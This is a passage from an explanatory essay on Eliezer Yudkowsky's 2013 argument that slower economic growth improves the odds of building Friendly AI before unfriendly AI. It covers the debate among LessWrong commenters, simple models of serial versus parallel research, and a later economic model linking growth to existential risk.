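# Yudkowsky's 2013 argument that slower economic growth favors Friendly AI

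## What Yudkowsky argued in 2013

In June 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, asked whether slower economic growth might improve humanity's odds of surviving that technology. His post *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compared two imagined worlds, one whose economy grows at 1% a year and one whose economy grows at 4%. He thought the slower-growing world probably had the better chance of building a safe AI before someone built an unsafe one. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk, and drew 175 comments.

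The percentages refer to real GDP growth, the yearly rise in an economy's output adjusted for inflation. Output doubles in about 18 years at 4% growth and in about 70 years at 1%. Over those 70 years, the faster economy grows more than fifteenfold.

### Friendly AI, stagnation and the order of inventions

"Friendly AI" (FAI) is Yudkowsky's term. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), he used it for an AI designed to be benevolent. In the 2013 debate, it meant a self-improving AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it rewrites itself. Unfriendly AI (UFAI) is any powerful AI that lacks this property. It need not be malicious, but Yudkowsky expected it to be fatal by default.

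One reader asked whether Friendly and unfriendly AI would need the same computing methods and differ only in their goals. The commenter knb answered that they also differ in what their builders have to know. To be sure that an AI will keep its original values, the builders must understand how the whole system works, which probably requires fairly clean and simple code. Without that understanding, a team could still get a working AI by combining many parts and running them on enormous hardware, but it would almost certainly be unfriendly, because friendly designs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A LessWrong reference entry, *friendly artificial intelligence*, uses the same asymmetry to define an "open problem" as one that people must solve to build a Friendly AI but plausibly need not solve to build a superintelligence with random values.

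According to the "Great Stagnation" thesis, current in 2013, growth and innovation in rich countries had slowed for decades. The recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis had made things worse. Most people who cared about the long-run future thought this was bad news. As an example of the "normal view", the commenter lukeprog cited *Flow-through effects* (2013), which the charity evaluator GiveWell had published four weeks before Yudkowsky's post. GiveWell argued that quality of life had improved by nearly every measure since the Industrial Revolution, that feared side effects such as acid rain had mostly receded, and that richer people seemed better able to organize around problems beyond their own lives. It granted that the world might have been safer from global catastrophes had development never begun, but judged that "a faster rate seems safer than a slower rate from here". In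 a follow-up the same year, GiveWell said it knew of no strong case that development in general worsens the odds for the future.

Yudkowsky accepted most of this. He had grown up reading pro-growth books, and thought that economic growth might account for most of the difference in human welfare between the Middle Ages and the present. He still considered "growth is good" an excellent first approximation for a future of steady technological progress. He disagreed with GiveWell only about AI, where GiveWell's evidence is thin because a record of past improvement is a weak guide to the risk of a disaster that can happen only once.

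He was also drawing on an older idea, that the order in which inventions arrive can matter more than their overall pace. Bostrom (2002), a philosopher at Oxford, named it differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps their sequence. In biology, that would mean developing vaccines and diagnostics early and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

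The idea is hard to apply. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which seems defensive but may tempt its owner to strike first. Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help against other threats such as self-replicating nanomachines, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later extended the principle to AI, arguing that work on AI safety should outpace work on AI capability, according to a guide to these terms by the research group Convergence Analysis. Economic growth is hard to classify because it speeds up nearly everything, and Convergence Analysis listed it both as something that might reduce risk and as something that might increase it. Yudkowsky gave a reason to think that speeding everything up equally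 would still favor unfriendly AI.

### The argument

Laid out step by step, it runs as follows.

1. The long-run future comes down to a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI.
2. If Friendly AI loses, the likeliest reason is the serial depth of the research needed for a theory of stable self-improvement. Failure to solve "goal transfer" comes second.
3. Unfriendly AI parallelizes better, because its builders can cobble together many pieces, while Friendly AI takes more mathematics and more insight.
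4. Unfriendly AI probably also gains more from raw computing power.
5. Economic growth puts more resources into both kinds of work.
6. Slower growth therefore lengthens the deadline to unfriendly AI and gives Friendly AI research more time to finish.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the prediction behind this race to the statistician I. J. Good. He proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. If that happened, the system's goals would determine what came next, and people might not get a second chance to set them correctly.

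Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of research steps in which each step depends on the one before it. A theory that takes ten such steps of two years each will take twenty years whether ten people work on it or a thousand. Work parallelizes if adding people who work at the same time finishes it sooner. For example, a program that takes 200 person-years of freely divisible work would take ten people twenty years and a hundred people two. If Friendly AI resembles the theory and unfriendly AI resembles the program, an economy that can afford ten times as many researchers would produce unfriendly AI sooner but not Friendly AI. Real projects involve both kinds of work, and whether Friendly AI parallelizes less well than unfriendly AI is the most disputed step in the argument.

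With a theory of stable self-improvement, an AI's builders could know that its goals would survive as it repeatedly rewrote its own code. Yudkowsky and his colleagues were working on a mathematical version of this at the time. They were trying to describe an agent that would approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. The most straightforward formalism ran into a difficulty of the kind Kurt Gödel found in arithmetic, where a formal system cannot prove its own soundness. Someone doing this work could easily come to see the field as a long chain of insights.

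Goal transfer is the problem of getting the intended goals into the machine. Wei Dai, another commenter, would have ranked it first because it seemed to him the more philosophical of the two problems, and humanity has far more untapped technical talent than philosophical talent. He added that an AI that could reliably pass on its values might need to design a successor only a few times, and could do so without a general theory of self-modification. His view affects the ranking of the problems more than it affects Yudkowsky's argument, since goal transfer also seems to depend on insight.

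Separately from his point about staff, Yudkowsky argued that economic growth brings more and faster computers, and that developers can use brute force in place of understanding when they only want to get something working. When a commenter asked about a world in which computing power improved by just 4 or 5% a year, he gave it a much higher chance of survival, because its first AIs would have to run on weak hardware and would need much better algorithms. He had felt "really relieved" on realizing that the speed of individual processors had stopped climbing as it used to. He was far surer that this was good news than that the Great Stagnation was.

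He summarized his argument by saying that higher growth "speeds up time". He preferred worlds in which the default path led to unfriendly AI in 2055 instead of 2035. The two dates illustrate this preference and are not calculated from a growth rate. He did not think any number of years would be enough, and wrote in the comments that even eighty would not make him relax.

### Three replies he answered in advance

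Yudkowsky agreed that growth would bring some money to Friendly AI, since it makes people richer and some of them give to effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. But he argued that growth also sends money to the AI field in general, which was mostly moving toward unfriendly AI and could make better use of additional workers.

Another hope was that a richer world might sooner develop intelligence amplification, technology that makes people smarter, and that smarter people might solve the hard problems. But Yudkowsky argued that the same scientific progress would also bring unfriendly AI sooner. Less Friendly AI research would be done before amplification arrived, and the smarter people would then have less time before unfriendly AI was built.

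More prosperity might also produce more geniuses, but some would work on Friendly AI and others on unfriendly AI. In the comments, James Miller imagined that genetic engineering might produce a generation of extremely intelligent children within fifteen years, who would need another fifteen or so to grow up and dominate the field. Faster economic growth wouldn't make them grow up any sooner, so it would make AI more likely to arrive first. Yudkowsky first asked whether such people would choose Friendly AI often enough to make up for its disadvantage, then added that smarter researchers probably help Friendly AI more than unfriendly AI. On this view, raising the quality of researchers has a different effect from raising their number.

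He answered all three replies the same way, saying that anyone who picks out one good effect of growth and ignores how growth also speeds up unfriendly AI can produce as many arguments for growth as they like. He is right that both effects should be counted, but this does not show that growth is harmful on balance. If Friendly and unfriendly AI research gained equally from growth, the extra money and talent would leave the odds about the same. His answer depends on the claim that unfriendly AI research parallelizes better, so it cannot also support that claim.

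### What he was asking people to do

In a note added to the post, Yudkowsky said that trying to slow the world economy would not be a good use of anyone's resources, because the effect would be very small and many ways of attempting it would be risky. He was asking whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to raise growth when they happen to come along.

This was a practical matter for Yudkowsky. He had ideas for raising a country's economic growth, including a network of robotic electric cars that he thought would be almost trivial to build with existing technology, and he had considered collecting them in a post called "The Nice Things We Can't Have". He thought the chance that the post would lead anyone to adopt them was tiny. Still, a small state might try one, and if it succeeded in China, Dubai or New Zealand, the United States might copy it. He felt inhibited from attempting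 things that would leave everyone worse off if they worked. He did not blame the effective altruists who were trying to increase growth directly, and said that "good and virtuous people" would typically take their position.

The commenter jmmcd suspected a bias toward the status quo, and asked whether the same good person should look for ways to reduce growth if it happened to be two points higher. The argument seems to imply that slowing growth is desirable wherever it can be done easily and safely. Yudkowsky came close to accepting this when Mitchell Porter asked, mockingly, whether Earths with dumber politicians also have a better chance. He replied that they would if slightly dumber politicians slowed growth and changed nothing else that mattered, and that it would be even better if they cut science funding and left growth alone. His only worry was that dumber politicians might make things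 worse in ways he had not imagined. His reasons for not trying to slow growth were therefore the possible side effects and how little any one person can do. He also made an exception for founders who give a noticeable share of a start-up's wealth to effective altruism, because they add far more to Friendly AI's small budget, proportionally, than the company adds to world growth.

In the post, Yudkowsky wrote, half-jokingly by his own description, that he ought to look for investments that would pay off if the whole developed world slowly went the way of Spain, because such histories would make up most of the surviving "Everett branches". In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality. If fast-growing branches tend to end in unfriendly AI, people who are still alive should expect to find themselves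 in a slow one. The commenter RolfAndreassen applied this idea to the recessions of the twenty-first century and Japan's two "lost decades", and others added the dot-com crash and Charles Babbage's unbuilt Analytical Engine. Another commenter, gjm, replied with a deadpan list of invented events that the reasoning would also "explain": Alan Turing never publishing his theory of computation, an earthquake killing everyone at the Dartmouth conference where AI research began, and computer chips ceasing to improve in the early 1980s. Computing has actually advanced with few serious interruptions, which is not what one would expect if survival had depended on setbacks. RolfAndreassen answered that our branch may just have come very close to disaster, but that reply would fit any history. The argument about growth doesn't depend on the remark, since the worlds with 1% and 4% growth can be ordinary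 hypothetical ones.

### How sure he was

When commenters challenged him, Yudkowsky narrowed the question. He asked whether the world would be in a better or worse position with respect to Friendly AI if the century of development from 1913 had taken ten fewer years, so that the world reached its 2013 level in 2003. He was not asking whether the world of 2013 would be wiser if it were poorer. His comparison holds wealth fixed and varies only the time people have had to think, and he found the question "a lot more subtle" in that form.

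Paul Christiano, a researcher who had taken part in MIRI's workshops, objected that the argument relied on too many uncertain claims. Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* by giving odds for them. He gave 5:1 or 10:1 that the future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI. He gave between 2:1 and 4:1 that Friendly AI involves insight-heavy problems that parallelize badly compared with the many ways of cobbling together an unfriendly AI. He gave 10:1 or better that present growth affects AI work at all. He did not multiply these odds together, but if each is conditional on the ones before it, and the last is exactly 10:1, the probability that all three claims are true is between 50% and 66%.

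This argument supports a tentative conclusion, and Yudkowsky claimed little more than that. He wrote that the debate had made him question his conclusion but not yet reject it. He thought the claim about parallelizing was the weakest part of the argument, although he found the case for the reverse even weaker. He also thought growth might have enough good effects to outweigh the harm he had described.

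## Does slower growth leave more safety research done in time?

Wei Dai gave a numerical example in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world currently does 10 units a year on the first and 1 unit a year on the second. Unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years if the economy never grows, and in about 35 years if the economy grows at 5% a year and both kinds of work grow with it. Unfriendly AI arrives first in both cases, so Dai cared about how long people would have to do something about it, or for something to happen that changed the odds.

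In both of Dai's cases, people would finish 100 units of Friendly AI work by the time unfriendly AI reaches 1,000, though Dai did not give this figure. Friendly AI starts with a tenth as much work as unfriendly AI and keeps that ratio as the economy grows, so the result is the same whether this takes 100 years or 35. The commenter mwengler made the same point without numbers, writing that a slower economy "merely delays the time at which one or the other happens" if it doesn't change the proportions of work that people do. In mwengler's view, slower growth would help only if everyone except Yudkowsky slowed down.

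Faster growth therefore hurts Friendly AI only if something that Friendly AI needs arrives at a pace that doesn't depend on growth. Dai thought this was an outside change in priorities. If such a change has a 1% chance of happening each year regardless of growth, the chance that it happens is 63% over 100 years and 30% over 35. Dai granted that faster growth might raise the yearly chance but doubted that the increase would be enough to make up for the shorter time. In his example, the yearly chance would have to almost triple.

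### Growth of 1% and 4%

Nobody in the thread put Yudkowsky's own growth rates into Dai's example. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose both kinds of work grow continuously at a rate g. The total work on unfriendly AI after T years is then 10(e^(gT) − 1)/g, which reaches 1,000 when T = ln(1 + 100g)/g. That takes 69 years at 1% growth and 40 years at 4%. In both cases, people have again done 100 units of Friendly AI work by the deadline.

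Now suppose that Friendly AI also needs a chain of insights that takes 50 years however many people work on it. The chain fits into 69 years but not into 40. This is the simplest form of the argument from serial depth, and it depends on the chain's length. A 30-year chain would fit into both worlds and an 80-year chain into neither, so the growth rate affects whether the chain is finished in time only if it takes between 40 and 69 years.

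Yudkowsky's second candidate for something that might grow independently of the economy was the rationalist and effective altruist movements. He replied to Dai that if anything changed the odds, it would probably come from these movements, which were growing faster than the economy. Suppose the movements grow at 10% a year in both worlds and Friendly AI work grows with them. Researchers would then finish all 2,000 units after 53 years, in time for the deadline in the slower economy but not in the faster one.

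The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who posted as owencb, called this "the strongest single argument that economic growth might currently be bad". But he pointed out that the movement's growth rate might itself depend on the economy's. The outcome depends on the elasticity, the percentage by which the movement's growth rate changes when the economy's changes by one percent. Cotton-Barratt expected it to lie between zero and one, and was more confident that it was above zero than that it was below one. Even a fairly low elasticity could allow researchers to finish in time in the faster economy. If 4% economic growth raised the movement's growth from 10% to 15%, they would finish Friendly AI in 38 years, just ahead of the 40-year deadline.

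The example also assumes that the movement grows 10% a year for 53 years. It would then be 200 times larger, and more than ten times as much work would be going into Friendly AI as into unfriendly AI. Outgrowing the economy for half a century is much harder than doing so for a decade or two.

### What extra researchers add

Most research falls somewhere between a pure chain and perfectly divisible work. Economists usually describe such research with a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, in which the rate of progress depends on research effort raised to a power. The research institute Epoch AI uses this formula in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* If the power is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the rate by only 41%. If it is 0, extra effort adds nothing, and progress depends only on how much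 time passes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which models AI research this way, calls a power below 1 a "parallelization penalty".

In Jones's formula, ideas can also become harder to find as technology advances. This increases the number of units that a goal requires by the same amount in a slow and a fast economy, so it can be left out of the comparison.

In the table below, effort on both kinds of AI starts at Dai's rates and grows with the economy. The last two columns show how many units of Friendly AI work people have finished when unfriendly AI arrives.

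| Power for unfriendly AI | Power for Friendly AI | 1% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 91 | 78 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 83 | 62 |
| 1 | 0 | 69 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 125 | 200 |

Slower growth leaves more Friendly AI work done if unfriendly AI research parallelizes better than Friendly AI research. With powers of 1 for unfriendly AI and 0.5 for Friendly AI, the slower economy gets about a third more Friendly AI work done than the faster one. If the powers are swapped, the faster economy gets more done, and by a larger margin. If they are equal, the growth rate makes no difference, even when both kinds of research parallelize badly. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires Friendly AI research to be harder to parallelize than unfriendly AI research.

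None of these totals comes near the 2,000 units that Friendly AI requires. On Dai's numbers, an extra 21 units would not save anyone unless priorities also changed. The extra units would matter more if the race were close.

Published estimates of the power don't settle which kind of work divides better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how far AI could accelerate technological progress, uses 0.75 for research across the whole economy, but a single figure for all research can't show a difference between two fields. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* mentions 0.4 as about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and recalls that it came from studies of software engineering. If that is right, it counts against Yudkowsky's argument, because he expected a large team to do well at cobbling together an unfriendly AI, and much of that work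 is writing software. With a power of 0.4 for unfriendly AI and 0.5 for Friendly AI, the totals are 105 units at 1% growth and 115 at 4%, which slightly favors the faster economy.

The post compares imaginary AI companies with different amounts of staff, computing power and serial time. If a company with plenty of staff but little time would make poor progress, AI capabilities research needs serial time too. Theory might still need more of it, but the gap would be smaller than the contrast between insight and cobbling suggests.

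Cotton-Barratt doubted the premise for a different reason. He thought that institutions such as peer review already let people work in parallel on naturally serial problems, and that this was how mathematicians had explored new areas fairly quickly. If so, extra work on Friendly AI would be only slightly less effective than it first appears. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives this some support. It argues that "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets a project use more researchers at once, has usually developed fast enough that a shortage of research inputs was the bigger obstacle. It predicts that the balance will shift if automation makes research inputs grow extremely quickly, but growth of 1% or 4% a year is far slower than that. This evidence concerns technology in general, however, and a young theoretical field with few trained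 people could be an exception.

The need for secrecy also made the work hard to divide. When a commenter asked how to make Friendly AI research easier to do in parallel, Yudkowsky described something like the Manhattan Project, in which a government that understood the danger would employ thousands of researchers and stop information from leaking. More people could then work on Friendly AI without helping anyone build an unfriendly one. He thought the research might still require many steps done in sequence, and he usually regarded such a project as politically impossible.

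The commenter jimrandomh thought that chip research was more likely to be serially limited than Friendly AI research. The semiconductor industry had so much money that it had probably exhausted the gains from parallel work, whereas Friendly AI research had very little money. Speeding up the economy might therefore leave Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, almost unchanged. This seems to me the best objection to treating the power as a fixed property of a subject, because a second team is often more useful in a tiny field than in a crowded one.

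If chip progress doesn't depend on economic growth, the argument can reverse. Suppose the hardware needed for unfriendly AI arrives in 50 years regardless of the economy, while Friendly AI work grows with the economy. People would finish 65 units of Friendly AI work by then at 1% growth and 160 at 4%. Yudkowsky answered that unfriendly AI depends mostly on the total volume of parallel work, so growth would matter even if Moore's law stayed the same. A richer world can also buy more chips at any given price. But his separate point about brute-force computing is weaker if growth does little to make chips cheaper.

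Another commenter, Vaniver, suspected that people overrate how serial their own work is and underrate it for everyone else's. He proposed imagining either two copies of yourself working for six months and then nobody for the next six, or one of you working for the whole year. The first option suits parallel work and the second suits serial work. You then ask which would be better for somebody in another field, and what makes the difference. Yudkowsky worked on Friendly AI and was judging unfriendly AI from outside, so he could have had this bias, although that doesn't make his judgment wrong. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt thought Yudkowsky's wish for more time "in which to work on FAI" suggested that he expected the people already in the field to do a large share of all the safety work. Cotton-Barratt himself expected many more people to join before anyone built AI, in which case the field's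 growth would matter more than the time available to its first members.

### More people, or more work from each person?

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, thought Yudkowsky had the effect of growth backwards, even granting everything else in his argument. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do, in sequence, work that several people would otherwise have shared. The number of AI researchers at any moment need not change much, but each in effect works for longer before a newcomer takes over and has to learn the subject from the beginning. Growth should therefore make research less parallel and especially help projects that are hard to divide among many people.

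On this view, growth is like slowing time down, because people can fit more into each year. Grace's examples were robotic cars and better coffee lids, which save researchers time they would have spent driving and putting lids on coffee. She suggested that growth seems to speed time up only to people who imagine everyone else getting faster and forget that they will too.

When Luke Muehlhauser quoted her in the thread, Yudkowsky replied that he expected Paul Christiano to disagree with her. Another commenter, Paul Crowley, had talked to both of them the day before and reported that Christiano seemed to find the argument strong. Yudkowsky called this "odd" and wondered whether he and Christiano were talking past each other entirely.

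Christiano, who thought the whole effect was tiny, then separated two meanings of "parallel". The first is how many people work at the same time. Growth leaves that number about the same, so its effect is neutral. The second is how many people share the project over its whole length. Growth reduces that number because each person completes a larger part, and this should help work that depends on insight. Christiano argued that Yudkowsky could be right about the direction of the effect only if such work suffered several times more from the first kind of parallelism than from the second. He accepted that growth might also draw some people into AI from other jobs, but expected few.

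One source of the disagreement is Yudkowsky's expectation that a richer planet would have more AI researchers. The other is whether growth speeds up thinking. If it speeds up thinking at the same rate as everything else, a chain of insights that would take 50 years at today's speed would take 41 years in the 1% economy and 27 in the 4% economy, and would be finished before the deadline in both. If growth doesn't speed up thinking at all, researchers have 40 years to think in the faster economy and 69 in the slower one. To make up the whole difference, researchers in the faster economy would have to do about 1.7 times as much thinking a year, on average, as those in the slower one.

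Freed time alone is unlikely to achieve this. Someone who works eight hours a day and sleeps for eight can at most double the hours spent on research, and only by doing nothing else. The rest would have to come from better tools, better teaching and easier collaboration. Grace acknowledged that growth might speed up many activities without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare, but she didn't find this obvious and considered it separate from the argument about parallelizing. Yudkowsky's argument nevertheless depends on this assumption. Some chains would need a smaller gain, however. For example, the 50-year chain would fit into the faster economy's 40 years if researchers worked through it about 1.25 times as fast as they do today.

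### Where the extra resources go

All of these calculations except the one about the movement assume that growth increases effort on safety and on AI capabilities by the same percentage. Cotton-Barratt thought this was the most important thing to check. He suggested that people in a prosperous society spend proportionally more on work that is a luxury in the short term. AI safety is that kind of work, whereas AI in general attracts money because it pays off soon. If so, safety has the higher elasticity, and growth would shift the balance toward it. He was tentative about this, and thought the rapid growth of effective altruism might make the present an exception.

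A higher elasticity can cancel a parallelization penalty. Suppose Friendly AI has a power of 0.5 and unfriendly AI a power of 1, but each 1% rise in output raises safety effort by 2% and other AI work by 1%. The extra effort then exactly offsets the penalty, and people again finish 100 units of Friendly AI work at either growth rate. The direction of the effect depends on which field has the larger product of power and elasticity, so knowing which one parallelizes better isn't enough to determine it.

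Growth may also speed up unfriendly AI less than Yudkowsky supposed. Jimrandomh thought that the scarce input was top programmers, and that growth alone can't produce more of them. A strong economy gives them more freedom to choose interesting projects over getting people to click on ads, but it also lets them retire earlier, and he couldn't tell which effect was larger. The commenter Kawoomba added that research is such a small part of world output that almost any other influence on it could outweigh the effect of growth, and Yudkowsky agreed.

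Later staffing figures show that neither field follows the economy closely. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and that their number had grown by about 21% a year since 2010. The true rate may be higher, because the estimate assumes that each organization has had its present staff since its founding, which inflates the early totals. The movement has thus long grown faster than the economy, as Yudkowsky expected. But a commenter on the analysis estimated that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30–40% a year, which would mean that safety was falling further behind.

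Both rates are far above population growth, so Grace's assumption of a roughly constant number of researchers doesn't fit AI's recent history. Excitement about AI itself probably explains much more of the hiring than general prosperity does, so the figures aren't enough to estimate the elasticities that Cotton-Barratt asked for. That would require knowing how many people each field would have hired if the economy had grown at a different rate.

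## Do the other effects of growth matter more?

The calculations so far count only what growth does to AI research. Growth also affects war, education, health and nearly everything else, and Paul Christiano thought these effects were so much larger that the one on AI research hardly mattered. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, he listed five claims that he thought the argument needed:

1. Whether people build Friendly or unfriendly AI matters more than anything else for future welfare.
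2. This will happen quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
3. The outcome depends mainly on whether a theory of stable goals is ready in time.
4. Compared with work on unfriendly AI, the main difficulty in developing this theory is its serial depth.
5. A 1% rise in economic activity this year noticeably changes how much AI work happens in parallel.

Christiano didn't see how anyone could defend a probability above one half for any of these five claims, and he put the probability that all five are true at less than 1%. If the claims were independent and each had a probability of one half, the chance that all five are true would be about 3%, so he presumably gave some of them a probability below one half.

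He then guessed that, if the whole argument were true, a sustained 1% rise in productivity might make the future 0.1% worse, and each year of it 0.002% worse. Multiplying the yearly figure by 1% gives 0.00002%, which he called "a ridiculously tiny effect". He would have expected other effects of growth to be larger even if he couldn't name any, and he guessed that growth does several orders of magnitude more good just by lowering the total risk of war.

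### The "unpacking fallacy"

Yudkowsky replied that a list like this can make almost anything look improbable. Before the moon landing, someone could have drawn up a long list of steps that seemed necessary. Some would have turned out not to be, and the list would have left out other ways of getting to the Moon. He called this the "unpacking fallacy". People who commit it also forget that each claim becomes more likely once the earlier ones are true, and they don't unpack the opposite conclusion, which might look even less likely.

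He didn't see why claim 2 mattered. He merged claims 3 and 4 because both depended on whether Friendly AI involves insight-heavy problems that parallelize badly. He also thought claim 5 made no sense as a separate question from claim 1, because if AI determines the long-run future, then growth matters in the long run only through AI. He gave the three remaining claims a combined probability of 50–66%, compared with Christiano's figure of less than 1%.

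Luke Muehlhauser pointed to psychological research on "unpacking". Chris Hallquist spent a few hours reading it and found that it mostly concerned lists of alternatives, whereas Christiano's claims must all be true together. In a 1994 experiment by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, for example, people gave a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to a death from "natural causes". Nick Beckstead added that such experiments show that people are inconsistent but not which answer is better, so one could just as well speak of a "failure to unpack fallacy".

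Christiano denied that he had committed a fallacy. He argued that the opposite of a detailed story about the future is a huge range of other possibilities, which can't be unpacked into a similar list. Events that look improbable when unpacked mostly were improbable beforehand, like the winning numbers in a lottery. He also gave some alternatives to Yudkowsky's picture, such as a case with two approaches to AI, one of which happens to turn out well and the other badly. Parallel work does no particular harm in most of these cases, and in some it helps.

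He compared Friendly AI to a dam that engineers must understand before they build it. He argued that it would be ridiculous to say hiring more engineers makes them less likely to understand the dam in time, just because one of them might stumble on an ad hoc way to build it. But a dam usually has a single owner, who can wait for the engineers to finish. Yudkowsky was worried about a race among many teams, any of which could finish first without understanding what it had built.

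The dispute over probabilities matters less than it seems. With Yudkowsky's 50–66% in place of Christiano's 1%, and Christiano's other guesses unchanged, each year of 1% higher productivity makes the future about 0.001% worse. If "several orders of magnitude" means at least a thousandfold, Christiano put the benefit from less war at 0.02% or more, at least fifteen times as large as that harm. But he gave no calculation for that figure, and Yudkowsky didn't find it obvious that moderately lower growth leads to world wars.

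### What growth doesn't speed up

Christiano agreed that speeding up everything equally would change nothing, but he argued that growth speeds up some things more than others. It speeds up the things people are trying to do, such as educating children, governing well and doing science. It doesn't speed up aging, disease or natural disasters, and it speeds up wars, accidents and resource depletion less than proportionally. If people are mostly trying to do good things, faster growth should therefore make the future better. His simplest example was that if everything becomes 1% more efficient and people age at the same rate, each person gets 1% more education over a lifetime.

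Wei Dai had reached the opposite conclusion by similar reasoning. Both considered events whose timing doesn't depend on growth, but Dai's example was a welcome change in priorities and Christiano's was a war. If the chance of a major war is 0.5% each year regardless of growth, the chance of one before unfriendly AI arrives is 29% at 1% growth and 18% at 4%, using the earlier deadlines of 69 and 40 years. Faster growth leaves less time for any such event, good or bad. Whether that helps depends on which kind of event is more likely and how much each would change the outcome.

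Christiano expected war to make AI more dangerous. People trying to win a war or avoid social collapse would be more willing to run a less safe AI or pursue less safe research. Competent governments without such pressures might fund safety work or help researchers coordinate. Luke_A_Somers, another commenter, thought a nation at war was less likely than a company to be satisfied with a limited "tool AI".

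The link between war and growth is less straightforward. Kawoomba gave the example of a cold war between China and the United States, which would slow the economy but greatly speed up research on technologies with military uses. Slow growth would then accompany faster AI research, and Yudkowsky's argument would fail for a different reason. Christiano's argument, however, requires only that fewer wars happen on the way to a given level of technology if growth is faster, not that slow growth causes wars.

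Yudkowsky wanted to know how the other effects of growth would change the very long-run future. He couldn't see how terrorism would make AI go badly, for example, because terrorists would never have the money or researchers that MIT, Google or Goldman Sachs have. He suspected that the underlying disagreement was about "local foom", a very fast rise in one AI system's abilities that leaves the rest of the world behind. If that happens, schools and governments have little time to respond, and the outcome depends mostly on work that researchers have already done. If AI instead improves gradually in many places, ordinary institutions have many more chances to affect the outcome.

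Christiano gave a very fast local foom a "pretty small probability", but thought that better education and public discussion would help even if one happened. When Yudkowsky asked for an example, Christiano imagined someone deciding whether to run an AI and correctly choosing to wait, or researchers being more willing to accept a sound argument that one line of research is safer than another. Yudkowsky asked how faster growth would bring this about, since the decision would come at the same level of scientific development but with less serial thought behind it.

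This was the point of his question about fitting the progress of 1913–2013 into ten fewer years. Part of Christiano's case still stands, since ten fewer years would have left less time for wars, and people would have got more education in each year of their lives. Katja Grace's objection that growth lets each person do more in a lifetime also stands.

Yudkowsky called growth's many other good effects the main weakness in his argument, but he wanted to hear "at least one plausible such good effect" that would hold up to the same scrutiny as his own argument. Dai wrote that he had assumed slower growth was good without thinking much about it, and that after reading the debate he should perhaps be less certain.

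### A model in which wealth buys safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, worked out one such effect in detail. He argued that the risk of human extinction may rise as an economy develops and then fall as people become rich enough to pay for safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chances of long-run survival. Philip Trammell, the economist who had supervised this work, joined him as co-author, and they replaced the original model with a simpler one.

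The new version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, starts with a world in which each level of technology, A, has a hazard rate δ(A), the chance per year of a catastrophe that permanently ends or ruins civilization. The total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time the world spends there, added up over all levels:

total risk = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA

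The probability of survival is e raised to minus this total. If technology always advances twice as fast, the world spends half as long at each level and the total risk halves, which would raise a 50% chance of survival to 71%. But the total is finite only if the hazard eventually falls toward zero. If it doesn't, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, however fast technology advances.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to fall because safety is a luxury, as Owen Cotton-Barratt had guessed in 2013. In their model, technology raises the hazard, but a society can lower it by consuming less than its technology allows, for example by banning risky processes or paying for pandemic detection. A sensible government keeps cutting consumption until the next cut would reduce welfare by more than the extra safety is worth.

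As people get richer, this balance changes. The change depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, a 1% rise in consumption is worth half as much to people who are four times as rich. The future that a catastrophe would destroy doesn't lose value in this way, so richer people will give up a larger share of their consumption to protect it. While people are poor, they give up nothing for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Later they give up more and more, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

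To illustrate this, they simulate an economy that grows at 2% a year from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap forward in technology, similar to the one in Yudkowsky's question about 1913–2013, raises that by about 0.7 percentage points, entirely because it skips ten years of danger. They chose some of the values to make the hazard's rise and fall easy to see, so the 65% isn't a forecast.

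### When the result fails

Some of the conditions concern whether a society can afford safety at all. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard never falls fast enough and a catastrophe is eventually certain, although macroeconomic estimates tend to put γ above 1. A catastrophe is also certain if technology raises the hazard so strongly that a society can't lower it while keeping its consumption steady.

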